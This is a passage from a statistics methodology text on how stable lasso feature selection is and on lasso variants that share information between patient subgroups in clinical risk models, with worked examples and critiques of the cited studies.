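The lasso's penalty is supposed to protect against overfitting, but the analyst has to estimate its strength from the same small dataset. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2021), in *Penalization and shrinkage methods produced unreliable clinical prediction models*, simulated data with 20 predictors, 15 of them noise, and an outcome that occurred in half the patients. They created 500 datasets at each size from 100 to 1,000 patients, tuned the penalty by cross-validation, and tested every model on 5,000 new patients. Penalties were least reliable in the smallest datasets, where overfitting is the greatest risk. The calibration slopes of some methods ranged from about 0 to 5 at those sizes, and the range narrowed to roughly 0.8 to 1.2 with large samples.

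Poor calibration is tolerable if the risk comes from the global model. But an unreliable penalty also makes the length of the feature list unreliable, which matters for explanation. *LASSO regression-based machine learning model for differentiating spinal tuberculosis, pyogenic spondylitis*, a 2026 clinical study, started with 50 variables and ran the lasso on 1,000 resampled datasets, tuning the penalty for the best predictions. The lasso kept 25 variables on average, with a range from 13 to all 50. Such variation could help explain why two Leiden subgroups with equal numbers of events had lists of 2 and 14 features.

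Repeating the cross-validation helps stabilize the penalty. For ridge regression, Riley and colleagues found that the penalty varied less when they tuned it on 200 resampled datasets and took the median. Switching from five folds to ten made almost no difference.

Choosing a heavier penalty than the one that predicts best also helps, because many penalties predict about equally well. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, simulated 100 features, half of them real. With mild correlation among the real features, the penalty that predicted best left 14 false features in the final list and missed 19 real ones. A heavier penalty, chosen for stability as well as fit, predicted almost as well, left no false features in the list and missed 20 real ones. A common way to choose a heavier penalty is the one-standard-error rule, which selects the heaviest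 penalty whose cross-validated score is within one standard error of the best.

### Selection frequencies

Selection frequencies show which predictors the data support firmly and which only just made the list, a difference that the list alone does not show. In *Risk prediction for 12-month post-prostatectomy urinary incontinence to support survivorship care*, the lasso kept eight predictors. Four, including age and whether the surgeon had spared the nerves, appeared in all 1,000 refits. The other four, including smoking and hypertension, appeared in 65% to 82%.

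Requiring the whole list of selected variables to return is a much stricter test of stability. *Selection instability and coefficient uncertainty in Cox modelling after Lasso selection* (Schemet, Groll and Friedrich-Welz, 2026) applied a lasso for survival data to 144 breast cancer patients with 48 events and 70 candidate genes, and the lasso selected four genes. In 500 simulated datasets, it selected each of these genes between 49% and 78% of the time, but it selected exactly the same four in only 0.6% of datasets, even though the model used to simulate the data contained only those genes. The 0.6% figure is low partly because a list with any extra gene counts as different.

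For a subgroup's list, the frequency of each feature is more useful than the frequency of the exact set. The question is then how high it should be. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, turn this into a formal method. They draw about 100 random halves of the patients, run the lasso on each, and keep the features whose selection frequency exceeds a threshold $\pi$, usually between 0.6 and 0.9. If the lasso keeps $q$ of the $p$ candidates on average, the expected number of false features in the final list is at most

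$$\frac{q^2}{(2\pi - 1)\,p}$$

With 1,000 candidate features, 20 features selected per half-sample and a threshold of 0.7, the bound on the expected number of false selections is 400/(0.4 × 1,000) = 1. Raising the threshold to 0.9 halves the bound. The analyst therefore only needs to control how many features each run keeps, rather than find the perfect penalty.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann showed the advantage on data from 115 bacterial samples with 4,088 genes. They scrambled all but six of the genes, so any scrambled gene that was selected was an error. An ordinary lasso with a cross-validated penalty selected 14 scrambled genes. When they ranked genes by selection frequency instead, the top four were all among the six unscrambled ones.

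The bound assumes that every noise feature is equally likely to be selected by mistake. Medical codes break this assumption, since some are common, some are rare, and some are closely related to a real risk factor. Shah and Samworth, in *Variable selection with error control* (2011), draw the halves in pairs that share no patients, and the same bound then holds even with a single pair. Small subgroups remain a practical problem. With 75 events, each half has only 37 or 38, and many real effects won't reach the threshold. According to *RobustModelMaker* (2026), which uses a default threshold of 70%, a feature can fall below the threshold and still be informative.

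Bootstrap lasso is a less drastic variant. *Choosing Clinical Variables for Risk Stratification Post-Acute Coronary Syndrome* (Myers, Huang and colleagues, 2019) used it to predict death within six months among heart patients. The study drew 100 random subsets, each with 80% of its 12,428 patients and the same death rate, and tuned the penalty separately for each. Of 198 features, 19 had nonzero coefficients in at least 90% of the subsets. On held-out patients, a ridge model with these 19 features had an AUROC of 0.852, compared with 0.859 for one with all 198. The short list therefore preserved nearly all of the model's ability to rank patients, unlike the top 20 in the kidney-injury study.

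The 90% in that study is easier to reach than 90% in stability selection. Two random 80% subsets share about four-fifths of their patients, while two random halves share only about half, so the lists from the larger subsets tend to overlap more. A selection frequency is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the samples and whether the analyst retuned the penalty. A true bootstrap draws patients with replacement, so the same patient can appear on both sides of a cross-validation split, which again favours too light a penalty. Drawing subsets without replacement avoids this.

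A selection frequency of 80% also doesn't mean an 80% chance that the effect is real. Nor is it a good estimate of how often the lasso would pick the feature in fresh data. *A New Perspective on High Dimensional Confidence Intervals* (2025) compares the two frequencies in simulations and finds a systematic bias that remains largely the same with subsamples.

### Scoring the stability of a whole list

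Subgroups are easier to compare when the stability of each one's feature list is summarized in a single number. The simplest is the Jaccard overlap, the number of features that two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. If two refits each select 20 features and share 12, they select 20 + 20 − 12 = 28 different features in total, so the overlap is 12/28, or 0.43.

Whether 0.43 is good depends on how many features there were to choose from. If the subgroup had only 30 candidates, two random lists of 20 would share 13.3 features on average, so sharing 12 is slightly worse than chance. Nogueira and colleagues correct for this. For $M$ refits and $d$ candidates, let $\hat p_f$ be the selection frequency of feature $f$ and $\bar k$ the average list length. Their index is

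$$\hat\Phi = 1 - \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{f=1}^{d} \frac{M}{M-1}\,\hat p_f(1-\hat p_f)}{\frac{\bar k}{d}\left(1-\frac{\bar k}{d}\right)}$$

The numerator is small when refits nearly always keep a feature or nearly always drop it. The denominator is the value to expect if each refit picked its features at random. The index is 1 when all the lists are identical and about 0 when they agree no more than chance. For the two lists of 20, it gives:

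| Candidates | Shared by chance | Jaccard | Stability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 13.3 | 0.43 | −0.20 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.4 | 0.43 | 0.59 |

Nogueira and colleagues borrow a scale on which values below 0.40 are poor and those above 0.75 are excellent. They also give confidence intervals. Their companion page, *How to Measure the Stability of Feature Selection*, has a few lines of Python that compute the index from a table of zeros and ones with one row per refit.

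More data doesn't guarantee a stable list of codes. Ding and colleagues studied 11.8 million patients with opioid prescriptions, 137,214 of whom had opioid use disorder. When they resampled the training data, the top 100 codes from an elastic net had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.689, so two lists typically shared about 82 codes. Lists for a subgroup with a few hundred events will be much less stable.

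A stable list can still be a poor one. The most stable of the five methods in that study, at 0.983, in effect scores each code by adding how often it occurs among patients with the disorder to how often it occurs among those without. Common codes therefore rank high whether or not they are related to opioids, and the list stays stable because the same codes are common in every resample.

### When codes swap places

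Much of the instability in a lasso's list of selected codes comes from correlated codes, which can replace one another in the model. In *A Stable Lasso*, Nouraie, Zhu and Muller (2025) try to reduce it by ranking predictors by predictive power, accounting for the correlations, and setting each predictor's penalty according to its rank. *Stability and interpretability of penalized logistic regression models*, a 2026 comparison on breast cancer data, found the lasso more sensitive to resampling than ridge regression, with the elastic net in between.

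Some of this instability is harmless for an explanation, though. Suppose four codes record high blood pressure almost interchangeably, and each refit keeps exactly one of them at random. Each code then has a selection frequency of 25%, so stability selection would discard all four, even though every refit included a code for high blood pressure.

The same thing may have happened to the two lists of 20. Suppose five of the eight mismatches are swaps like this, such as metformin on one list and a diabetes code on the other. If we count by condition, the lists share 17 of 23 entries, and the Jaccard overlap rises from 0.43 to 0.74.

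When refits swap one related code for another, the analyst can count how often a refit keeps at least one code from the group, as Meinshausen and Bühlmann suggest for sets of related variables. Merging the group's codes before fitting also prevents the swaps. If nobody has grouped the codes, the analyst can use a stability index that accounts for similarity between features, measured by their correlation. *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (2020) compares such indices.

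Grouping can also make noise look stable. If a group has 30 noise codes and each is selected independently in 5% of refits, at least one will be selected in $1 - 0.95^{30}$, or 79%, of refits. The groups should therefore be small, and the analyst should fix them before looking at results. Shuffling the outcomes among patients and rerunning the whole procedure shows how often each group would be selected by chance.

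An invented subgroup of 1,500 patients with 200 events shows what the final list might look like. Coefficients are on the 0/1 scale.

| Condition | Coefficient | Frequency, best single code | Frequency, any code in group | Patients | Events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clotting disorder | 0.9 | 55% | 55% | 9 | 4 |
| Raised glucose | 0.7 | 88% | 94% | 120 | 30 |
| Obesity | 0.4 | 38% | 96% | 340 | 68 |

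A bare list would rank the clotting disorder first, based on four events. It would rank obesity last, and a threshold on single codes would remove it, even though obesity has the highest group frequency of the three. The clotting disorder may well be a real risk factor, but the data from this subgroup are not enough to establish that, so the list should either show it to nurses with a warning or leave it out.

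## Sharing information between subgroups

A separate lasso for the women with a history of both diabetes and hypertension is trained on only 89 women, although much of what raises their risk probably also raises risk for the other 7,256 women in the training data. The global model is trained on all of them but allows only one coefficient per code. A compromise is to give each subgroup its own coefficients, but fit them all together and penalize every difference between subgroups.

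### A common part and a deviation

Write the coefficient of code $j$ in subgroup $k$ as a common part plus a deviation, $\beta_{jk} = \mu_j + \delta_{jk}$. The data shared lasso penalises both:

$$\min_{\mu,\,\delta}\; \sum_i \ell_i + \lambda\Big(\sum_j |\mu_j| + \sum_k r_k \sum_j |\delta_{jk}|\Big)$$

As before, $\ell_i$ is the misfit for patient $i$. The constant $r_k$ sets the penalty on a deviation in subgroup $k$ relative to the penalty on a common effect. *Data Shared Lasso* (Gross and Tibshirani, 2016) and *Regression modeling on stratified data with the lasso* (Ollier and Viallon, 2015) proposed this model independently.

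If every $r_k$ is very large, all the deviations are zero and the result is the global model. If the $r_k$ add up to less than 1, the common part vanishes and the model becomes a separate lasso for each subgroup. Suppose a code has a coefficient of 0.3 in every subgroup. The penalty is $0.3\lambda$ if the model treats this as a common effect, and $0.3\lambda$ times the sum of the $r_k$ if it uses deviations. When that sum is below 1, the deviations always have the smaller penalty. According to *Data Sharing and Resampled LASSO* (Maurya, 2017), Gross and Tibshirani suggest $r = 1/\sqrt{K}$ as the default for $K$ subgroups of equal size. The sum is then $\sqrt{K}$, which is above 1, so there is some sharing.

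Gross and Tibshirani tried the method on a credit-card promotion that had very little effect on the average customer. Sending it to one subgroup could raise the share of people who took the card by 15%, an effect that was diluted in the average over all customers.

### One code in four subgroups

Suppose there are four subgroups of equal size, and a code adds 1.0 to a numerical outcome in subgroup D but 0.2 in A, B and C. The code is standardised in each subgroup and uncorrelated with the other codes. The noise threshold $c$ is 0.1 for the whole dataset and therefore 0.2 for a single subgroup, which has a quarter of the patients. The penalty matches the 0.1 threshold in the global model and the shared fits below, and the 0.2 threshold in the separate lassos.

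| Subgroup | True effect | Least squares | Separate | Shared, r = 0.5 | Shared, r = 1 | Global |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| D | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.30 |

The separate lassos subtract 0.2 from each least-squares estimate, which removes the code from two lists. The global model takes the average of the four estimates, 0.40, and subtracts 0.1.

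The shared fit uses a default penalty weight of 0.5 on the deviations, which gives them a threshold of 0.2, the same as in a separate lasso. D's estimate is far enough from the others that its deviation is nonzero, and its coefficient is 0.75, which is 0.2 below its estimate. The penalty on the common part requires the total shrinkage over the four subgroups to be 4 × 0.1 = 0.4. D accounts for half of that, so the shrinkage for A, B and C must add up to the other 0.2. Their estimates add up to 0.65, so their shared coefficient $\mu$ satisfies $0.65 - 3\mu = 0.2$, which gives $\mu = 0.15$. Raising the penalty weight moves D's coefficient towards the others, and at a weight of about 1.6 its deviation becomes zero.

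The shared fit with $r = 0.5$ has deviations of 0, 0, 0 and 0.60, so the code matters in all four subgroups and much more in D. The separate lists include the code for C and D but not for A and B, which wrongly suggests that C resembles D. C's estimate was slightly high by chance and just cleared the threshold. Practitioners can see how a subgroup differs from its nonzero deviations in the shared fit. If they compare separate lists instead, they will find real differences mixed with codes whose estimates happened to fall near a threshold.

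A deviation is always a difference from the common part, so a screen that described it as a difference from "other patients" would be wrong. Ollier and Viallon show that the common part is a kind of weighted median of the subgroup coefficients, with zero included as an extra value. This works well because one unusual subgroup barely moves a median, whereas using the average would make all four subgroups appear to deviate. With only two equal subgroups and the default penalty, the common part is the smaller of the two effects if they have the same sign and zero if they don't. The blood-pressure prescription whose opposite effects cancelled out in the global model would therefore have no common effect and two deviations, which is a fair description of it.

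### Fitting it with ordinary lasso software

The analyst can fit this model without special software. She copies the feature columns once for each subgroup, sets the rows of all other patients in each copy to zero, and divides the copy for subgroup $k$ by $r_k$. She then runs an ordinary lasso on the original columns and the copies together. The coefficients on the original columns are the common parts, and the coefficients on the copies, divided by $r_k$, are the deviations. Ollier and Viallon point out that this also works for logistic regression and survival models, and *Data Shared Neighbourhood Selection for multi-condition network inference* (2026) uses the same technique to estimate how networks of variables differ between conditions.

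With four subgroups, the pregnancy data would have more than half a million columns, but software for sparse matrices doesn't store the zeros, which reduces the memory needed.

Each subgroup also needs its own intercept, preferably unpenalized, because complication rates differ greatly between the four pregnancy subgroups. With a single intercept, the model would have to account for these differences through the codes, and any code that most women in a high-risk subgroup have would get a spurious deviation.

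Scaling is the easiest part to get wrong. For subgroups of different sizes, Ollier and Viallon set $r_k$ proportional to $\sqrt{n_k/n}$, where $n_k$ is the number of patients in the subgroup. This penalises deviations less in small subgroups, but a small subgroup also contributes little to the total misfit, so a deviation there reduces the misfit only slightly. Together, these effects give a threshold proportional to $\sqrt{n/n_k}$, which matches the noise in the subgroup's estimates. Software that standardises every column before fitting has already made this correction. Applying it twice gives every subgroup the threshold of the whole dataset, which produces many false deviations in small subgroups.

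In the pregnancy training data, these penalties would be 0.93 for women with no history, 0.31 for hypertension, 0.16 for diabetes and 0.11 for both. They add up to about 1.5, so the subgroups would share information. An effect peculiar to women with both histories would still have to be about nine times the global threshold to show up, so most of their deviations would be zero and their list would be close to the common one. That is a better fallback than an empty or noisy list, but the zeros would mostly reflect the shortage of data.

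### The trouble with a reference subgroup

Epidemiologists often choose one subgroup as the reference and add interaction terms for the others, which gives the same model with the reference subgroup's deviations fixed at zero. The choice of reference doesn't affect the predictions in ordinary regression, but it does under a lasso penalty because it determines how many nonzero terms the model needs. In the example above, the model needs A's coefficient and one difference, for D, if A is the reference, but D's coefficient and three differences if D is the reference.

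Ollier and Viallon illustrate this with leukaemia cells that were developing into another cell type, measured at eight time points with 120 cells at each. They modelled the activity of one gene, EGR2, from that of 44 others. Most methods estimated that EGR2's association with the gene MYB was weak or absent at the start and constant from one hour onwards. The lasso detected no change when the starting point was the reference. The data shared lasso detected the pattern without requiring a choice of reference.

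They also prove conditions for reliably recovering the right pattern. For equal subgroups with uncorrelated predictors, these conditions require that fewer than a third of the subgroups depart from the common value, if the same limit applies to every predictor. With four subgroups, only one can differ from the common value for any given code. A different subgroup can differ for each code, whereas a fixed reference subgroup has to be typical for every code.

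### Penalising the differences directly

The joint lasso of Dondelinger and Mukherjee (2018), in *The joint lasso*, has no common part. It penalises the gap between every pair of subgroups:

$$\min_{\beta}\; \sum_k \Big[\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i \in k}\big(y_i - x_i^{\top}\beta_k\big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |\beta_{jk}| + \gamma \sum_{k' > k} \tau_{kk'} \sum_j (\beta_{jk} - \beta_{jk'})^2\Big]$$

When $\gamma = 0$, the method fits a separate lasso to each subgroup, and a very large $\gamma$ forces all the subgroups to have the same coefficients. The weights $\tau_{kk'}$ can increase the penalty on differences between subgroups that are expected to be similar, though weighting made little or no difference in the three real datasets.

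Squaring the gaps makes the models easier to fit but harder to explain. Two gaps of 0.1 add half as much to the penalty as one gap of 0.2, so the penalty reduces large differences strongly but leaves many small ones. Subgroups A, B and C would keep slightly different coefficients, and D's would move much closer to theirs. A second version penalises absolute gaps and can make coefficients exactly equal, but it takes longer to fit.

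The absolute version can also find clusters, such as two subgroups that share one value and two that share another, which a single common part can't represent. Ollier and Viallon compared a method of this kind with their own on simulated data with 20 subgroups. The method that penalises all pairs predicted better when many subgroups shared a second value and there were enough patients for the number of predictors. Their own method predicted better with 500 predictors and scattered deviations, which is closer to claims data.

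Dondelinger and Mukherjee simulated nine subgroups with 250 samples in total and varied how many of them had the same coefficients. The joint lasso outperformed the global and separate lassos when only some subgroups shared coefficients, and it also did well when all or none did. They then predicted two-year decline on a memory and thinking test for 767 people, in four subgroups ranging from normal cognition to Alzheimer's disease, using clinical data and 20,000 genetic variants. The joint lasso had smaller errors than the global model, especially in the Alzheimer's subgroup. They left the separate models out of the plot because those models performed so badly.

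The results for 24 cancer drugs, tested on about 500 cell lines, were less dramatic. For most drugs, the squared version predicted at least about as well as the global model, and the absolute version was usually indistinguishable from it. The gains were modest in a third dataset, on the nerve disease ALS. Two of its three subgroups depend on whether a patient's functional score was rising or falling, and the outcome is the later slope of the same score. The paper doesn't specify which months the subgroup definition covers. If they include the outcome period, nobody could assign a new patient to a subgroup before the outcome was known.

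Dividing each subgroup's misfit by its size $n_k$ gives every subgroup the same total weight. In the pregnancy data, each woman with both histories would count 71 times as much as a woman with neither. Dondelinger and Mukherjee acknowledge that subgroups of very unequal size may need different settings, and the data shared lasso is easier to recommend for such subgroups.

### Starting from the global fit

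Many teams already have a global model and don't want to replace it. The pretrained lasso of Craig and colleagues uses that model as a starting point. The idea came from a study of ten cancers in which a single model and separate models performed about equally well, though the single model did slightly better in the rarer cancers.

The method first fits a global lasso, which gives patient $i$ a score $\hat s_i$. Each subgroup then gets its own lasso, with an intercept $m_k$:

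$$\min_{m_k,\,\beta_k}\; \frac12 \sum_{i\in k}\big(y_i - (1-\alpha)\hat s_i - m_k - x_i^{\top}\beta_k\big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j w_j|\beta_{jk}|$$

The term $(1-\alpha)\hat s_i$ is an offset, a fixed amount added to the subgroup model's score. The penalty factor $w_j$ is 1 for features that the global model kept and $1/\alpha$ for all others. At $\alpha = 1$ the offset is zero and all the factors are 1, which gives an ordinary subgroup lasso. At $\alpha = 0$ the offset is the whole global score, and the subgroup model can only adjust the coefficients of features already in the global model. Cross-validation chooses a value in between, which can differ by subgroup.

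Run the code from the earlier table through this with $\alpha = 0.5$. The global coefficient is 0.30, so the offset supplies 0.15. That leaves 0.03, 0.04, 0.13 and 0.80 to explain, and with the separate lassos' threshold of 0.2 only D keeps anything, namely 0.60. The totals are 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.75, exactly as in the shared fit. (The agreement is a coincidence of these numbers.)

By design, the pretrained lasso is less likely to select a code that the global model dropped. Suppose another code has an estimate of 0.36 in D and zero elsewhere. Its average is 0.09, just below the global threshold, so the global model drops it. With $\alpha = 0.5$, its penalty doubles and its threshold in D rises to 0.4, so the pretrained lasso drops it too. A separate lasso and the data shared lasso would both give it a coefficient of 0.16. A team that splits its patients to find risk factors the global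 model missed should therefore also check the results at values of $\alpha$ close to 1.

Craig and colleagues tested the method on 714 patients across three types of cancer, using 2,000 genes to predict the time until the disease returned. The C-index in the table is the equivalent of the AUROC for survival times, and 0.5 again means guessing.

| | Pancreas | Prostate | Stomach |
|---|---|---|---|
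| Patients | 72 | 384 | 258 |
| Genes kept, separate | 1 | 11 | 40 |
| Genes kept, pretrained | 22 | 27 | 16 |
| C-index, global | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| C-index, separate | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| C-index, pretrained | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.49 |

The large apparent benefit of sharing for pancreatic cancer, where the separate lasso found only one gene, is uncertain. The test set was a fifth of the data, or about 14 pancreatic patients, and a C-index from so few patients could easily be off by 0.15 or more. For prostate cancer, pretraining did no better than a separate model, and for stomach cancer none of the methods worked. Craig and colleagues describe choosing the 2,000 genes by their association with the outcome before dividing the data, which would make all three methods appear more accurate than they are.

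A simulation with ten groups of 100 patients and 500 features gives better support. Pretraining on an outside dataset predicted nearly as well as having that dataset's records when the groups had effects in common, and did not worsen predictions when they had none. The second step needs only the global model's coefficients, so a small hospital could use a large insurer's model without seeing the insurer's patient data.

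### Subgroups formed by combinations of conditions

All these methods treat subgroups as interchangeable labels. In the pregnancy data, however, women with both histories have something in common with women who have only one. Huling, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *Risk prediction for heterogeneous populations*, built a model of hospital admission around this kind of overlap. They assume that a predictor that matters for patients with one condition also matters for patients who have that condition and another, but a predictor can matter only for patients with both.

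A group-lasso penalty can enforce this with overlapping blocks. For example, one block could contain a predictor's coefficient for patients with diabetes only, a second its coefficient for patients with hypertension only, and a third those two coefficients plus the one for patients with both conditions. The penalty sets whole blocks to zero. The coefficient for both conditions appears only in the third block, so it can be zero only if the other two are. The sizes of the nonzero coefficients remain free, so the penalty gives a small subgroup some help in choosing predictors but less in estimating their effects.

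### hierNest: diagnoses within categories

With hundreds of subgroups that don't overlap, this approach no longer works, according to Jiang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous readmission prediction with hierarchical effect decomposition and regularization*. US hospitals assign every stay to one of several hundred diagnosis groups for billing, and each of those belongs to a broad category such as the circulatory system. Their method, hierNest, adds a level to the common-plus-deviation model. For predictor $j$ and diagnosis group $d$ in category $M$,

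$$\beta_{jd} = \mu_j + \eta_{jM} + \delta_{jd}$$

so a coefficient is the sum of an overall effect, a category effect and a diagnosis effect. Two heart diagnoses can share a deviation from everyone else without each having to find it alone.

There are two versions. One puts a lasso penalty on every term. The other uses overlapping blocks:

$$\lambda \sum_j \Big[\lVert\theta_j\rVert_2 + \sum_M \big(\alpha_1 \lVert\theta_{jM}\rVert_2 + \alpha_2 \lVert\theta_{jM}\rVert_1\big)\Big]$$

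Here $\theta_j$ contains the effects of predictor $j$ at every level, and $\theta_{jM}$ contains its category effect for $M$ and the diagnosis effects beneath it. The norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of squares, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of absolute values. Penalising $\lVert\cdot\rVert_2$ can set a whole block of effects to zero, so a predictor can leave the model entirely or lose all its effects in one category. An overall effect can be zero only if the predictor has no effect anywhere. Jiang and colleagues say that a category effect, likewise, can be zero only if the diagnosis effects below it are all zero, but the last term penalises each category effect individually, so a category effect can be zero even when the diagnosis effects below it are not.

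The data cover 66,885 hospital stays by Medicare patients at a Midwestern health system from 2016 to 2020, with 3,291 predictors. In 17% of stays, the patient had an unplanned readmission or died within 30 days. With 24 categories and 536 diagnosis groups, the model has 1,846,812 possible coefficients.

Jiang and colleagues tested the models on one held-out hospital and, separately, on all stays from 2020, and averaged the AUROC over the categories. The block version of hierNest had the highest average on both test sets. A lasso fitted separately in each category did worse than every other method except a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. The researchers didn't try fitting a separate lasso for each diagnosis group, because most groups were far too small.

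This is direct evidence against splitting completely, but the size of hierNest's lead is uncertain. The held-out hospital had 1,378 stays, with an average of fewer than 60 stays and about ten events per category, so the AUROCs for individual categories must vary a lot by chance. The methods' results were much closer on the 13,016 stays from 2020.

The final model kept 168 predictors, and 53 of them had the same effect in every diagnosis group. Those 53 belong in every patient's explanation and can be presented without mentioning subgroups. The other 115 are harder to explain because their effects vary between groups. The model has 13,116 nonzero coefficients, of which 257 are category effects and 12,691 are diagnosis effects. Although the penalty selected few predictors, those that vary have about 110 diagnosis effects each on average.

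Fourteen of the 24 categories had no effects of their own, and Jiang and colleagues conclude that these diagnoses share one risk model. That is believable for infectious diseases, which have 6,074 stays, but 11 of the 14 categories have fewer than 1,000 stays, and eye diseases have 29. The smallest category with its own effects and a listed size is a group of blood and other cancers, which has 625 stays and the highest event rate, 39%.

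The simulations used 60 predictors and 40 diagnosis groups in ten categories. When category effects were as large as diagnosis effects, the block version performed best with 30 or 50 patients per diagnosis group, and the regularised methods were about equal with 200. When category effects were much smaller, the block version's advantage was more consistent. Jiang and colleagues generated the coefficients so that a diagnosis effect could exist only where a category effect did, which suits their method. They didn't include separate lassos in the simulations, so the results don't show how many patients per group separate models would need to perform as well.

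The version with a plain lasso penalty did about as well in the simulations as an ordinary lasso, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to the heavy penalties it puts on small groups. They multiply the penalty by $(n/n_d)^{1/4}$, where $n_d$ is the size of the diagnosis group, and call this similar to Ollier and Viallon's weight, but that weight falls as a subgroup gets smaller, while this one rises. With 40 equal groups, the deviation threshold needs to be about 6 times the common one to account for noise alone. Under the linear approximation used earlier, Jiang and colleagues' threshold is about 16 times the common one if the software standardises the columns and 100 times if it doesn't. Few deviations could exceed a threshold that high, so the result is weak evidence about how the data shared lasso performs with its usual weights.

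### When separate models are still the better choice

A subgroup with plenty of events gains little from sharing. For the heart surgery patients in the kidney-injury study, a separate model did about as well as the personalised models that started from the global coefficients. Sharing also has a drawback if the subgroups have little in common. Dondelinger and Mukherjee note that fusing coefficients may not help when the groups are entirely different, and that simple pooling may be better when the groups are small and nearly the same.

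Another reason to fit separate models is that subgroups may have different features recorded. The joint lasso and the other methods need a value for each feature in every subgroup, whereas the separate models for stent patients could each use a different set of measurements. *A hierarchical spike-and-slab model for pan-cancer survival using pan-omic data* presents a Bayesian model that allows the recorded variables to differ between groups and shares information about the ones they have in common, but fitting and checking it takes more expertise than running a lasso.

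The last reason is simplicity, since a separate lasso has one penalty to tune and a reviewer can check it using only that subgroup's patients. In a shared model, new data from one subgroup can change the coefficients for all the others, so a nurse's list for a woman with diabetes might change because the insurer enrolled more women without it. A team that can't monitor these changes may prefer to fit separate models for its two or three largest subgroups and use the global model's contributions to explain predictions for everyone else.

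## Checking whether a difference between subgroups is real

When a team fits a separate lasso model to each of its largest subgroups, a code selected in only one subgroup may still matter in the others. Suppose a code has the same effect in four subgroups, and each lasso independently has a 70% chance of selecting it. All four models will select the code 24% of the time, and none will select it 1% of the time. The other 75% of the time, only some of the models will select it, even though its effect is the same in all four subgroups.

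### Testing the difference itself

Statisticians know this mistake from significance tests. *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”*, a blog post by Andrew Gelman, compares two experiments. One estimates an effect of 25 and the other an effect of 10, each with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of 10. The first estimate is significant, with a p-value of 1.2%, and the second isn't. But the difference between them is 15, with a standard error of $\sqrt{10^2 + 10^2} = 14.1$, so it could easily be chance. A lasso that removed every estimate below 20 would keep only the first. Gelman and Stern (2006) make the same argument in a journal article.

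The problem also affects results far from the cut-off. *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) compares a p-value of 0.2, which most researchers would ignore, with one of 0.005, which they would treat as strong evidence. The underlying estimates are 1.3 and 2.8 standard errors from zero. If they come from identical experiments, the difference between them is only about 1.1 times its own standard error.

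The meta-analysis *Venous thromboembolism risk in adults with hereditary thrombophilia* gives odds ratios, with 95% intervals, for blood clots in people with an inherited shortage of one of three proteins that limit clotting. Patients at risk of a recurrent clot are a subgroup who have already had at least one.

| Shortage of | First clot | Recurrent clot |
|---|---|---|
| Protein C | 2.70 (1.14–6.43) | 1.97 (0.60–6.53) |
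| Protein S | 2.71 (2.14–3.43) | 1.59 (0.54–4.67) |
| Antithrombin | 2.54 (0.64–10.10) | 2.13 (1.09–4.13) |

Protein C and protein S are significant only for first clots, and antithrombin only for recurrent ones, but this doesn't show that their effects differ between the groups. The antithrombin estimate is lower for recurrent clots than for first clots, and is significant only because it is more precise. For protein C, the odds ratio for first clots is 1.37 times the one for recurrent clots, with a 95% interval from about 0.3 to 6, so the data are compatible with a much stronger effect in either group.

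To compare a code's coefficients $b_1$ and $b_2$ in two subgroups with no patients in common, the analyst needs a confidence interval for the difference:

$$(b_1 - b_2) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_1^2 + \mathrm{SE}_2^2}$$

Both models should contain the same codes and be fitted without a penalty, because a lasso shrinks coefficients by different amounts in subgroups of different sizes. A single model with an interaction between the history and every code gives the same answer. If patients contribute several rows or move between subgroups, the analyst should resample whole patients and recompute the difference each time.

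Confidence intervals for differences between subgroups are usually wide. If a coefficient estimated from all patients has a standard error of $s$, the estimate from each half of the data has a standard error of $\sqrt{2}\,s$, and the difference between the two estimates has a standard error of $2s$. Estimating the difference as precisely as the overall effect therefore takes four times as many patients, or about 11 times as many if one subgroup contains a tenth of the patients, so a non-significant interaction is weak evidence that two effects are equal.

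### Correcting for many comparisons

Four subgroups make six pairs, so comparing every pair on 200 codes takes 1,200 tests. If no effects differed, about 60 of these tests would have a p-value below 0.05. Testing each code once for any difference among the four subgroups reduces the number of tests to 200 and the expected number of false alarms to ten.

Suppose the four smallest of the 200 p-values are 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.0006 and 0.002, and the others are all above 0.05. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives a limit of 0.00025, so only the first code passes. The Benjamini–Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among those reported. It compares the $k$-th smallest p-value with $k \times 0.00025$, so the first three codes pass. This method is reasonable for choosing codes to investigate further, but less so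 for supporting a claim that will change care.

Testing fewer codes also helps, if the analyst chooses them fairly. Jonker, van Schijndel and Cator (2024), in *Two-stage testing for interactions in a high dimensional setting*, screen the interactions first and then test only those that pass. They prove that, under some assumptions, the statistics from the two stages are independent in large samples, which increases the procedure's power. Choosing the codes that differ most between two lists and testing only those has no such justification.

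Sometimes the team only needs to know whether the subgroups differ at all. *Two-Sample Testing in High-Dimensional Models* (2012) proposes a direct test of whether two populations have different regression models. *Two-sample testing of high-dimensional linear regression coefficients via complementary sketching* (Gao and Wang, 2020) develops a test for linear regression that works even when the data are too sparse to estimate each coefficient.

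Simulation gives a rougher answer but needs only ordinary software. The analyst fits one model with shared coefficients and a separate intercept for each subgroup, uses it to generate new outcomes for the real patients, and refits the subgroup lassos. Repeating this a few hundred times shows how much the lists of selected features differ even when the effects are the same in every subgroup. A similar benchmark would help interpret the five top-20 lists in the diabetic kidney disease study, which together contain 58 different features.

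### Why ordinary p-values fail after the lasso

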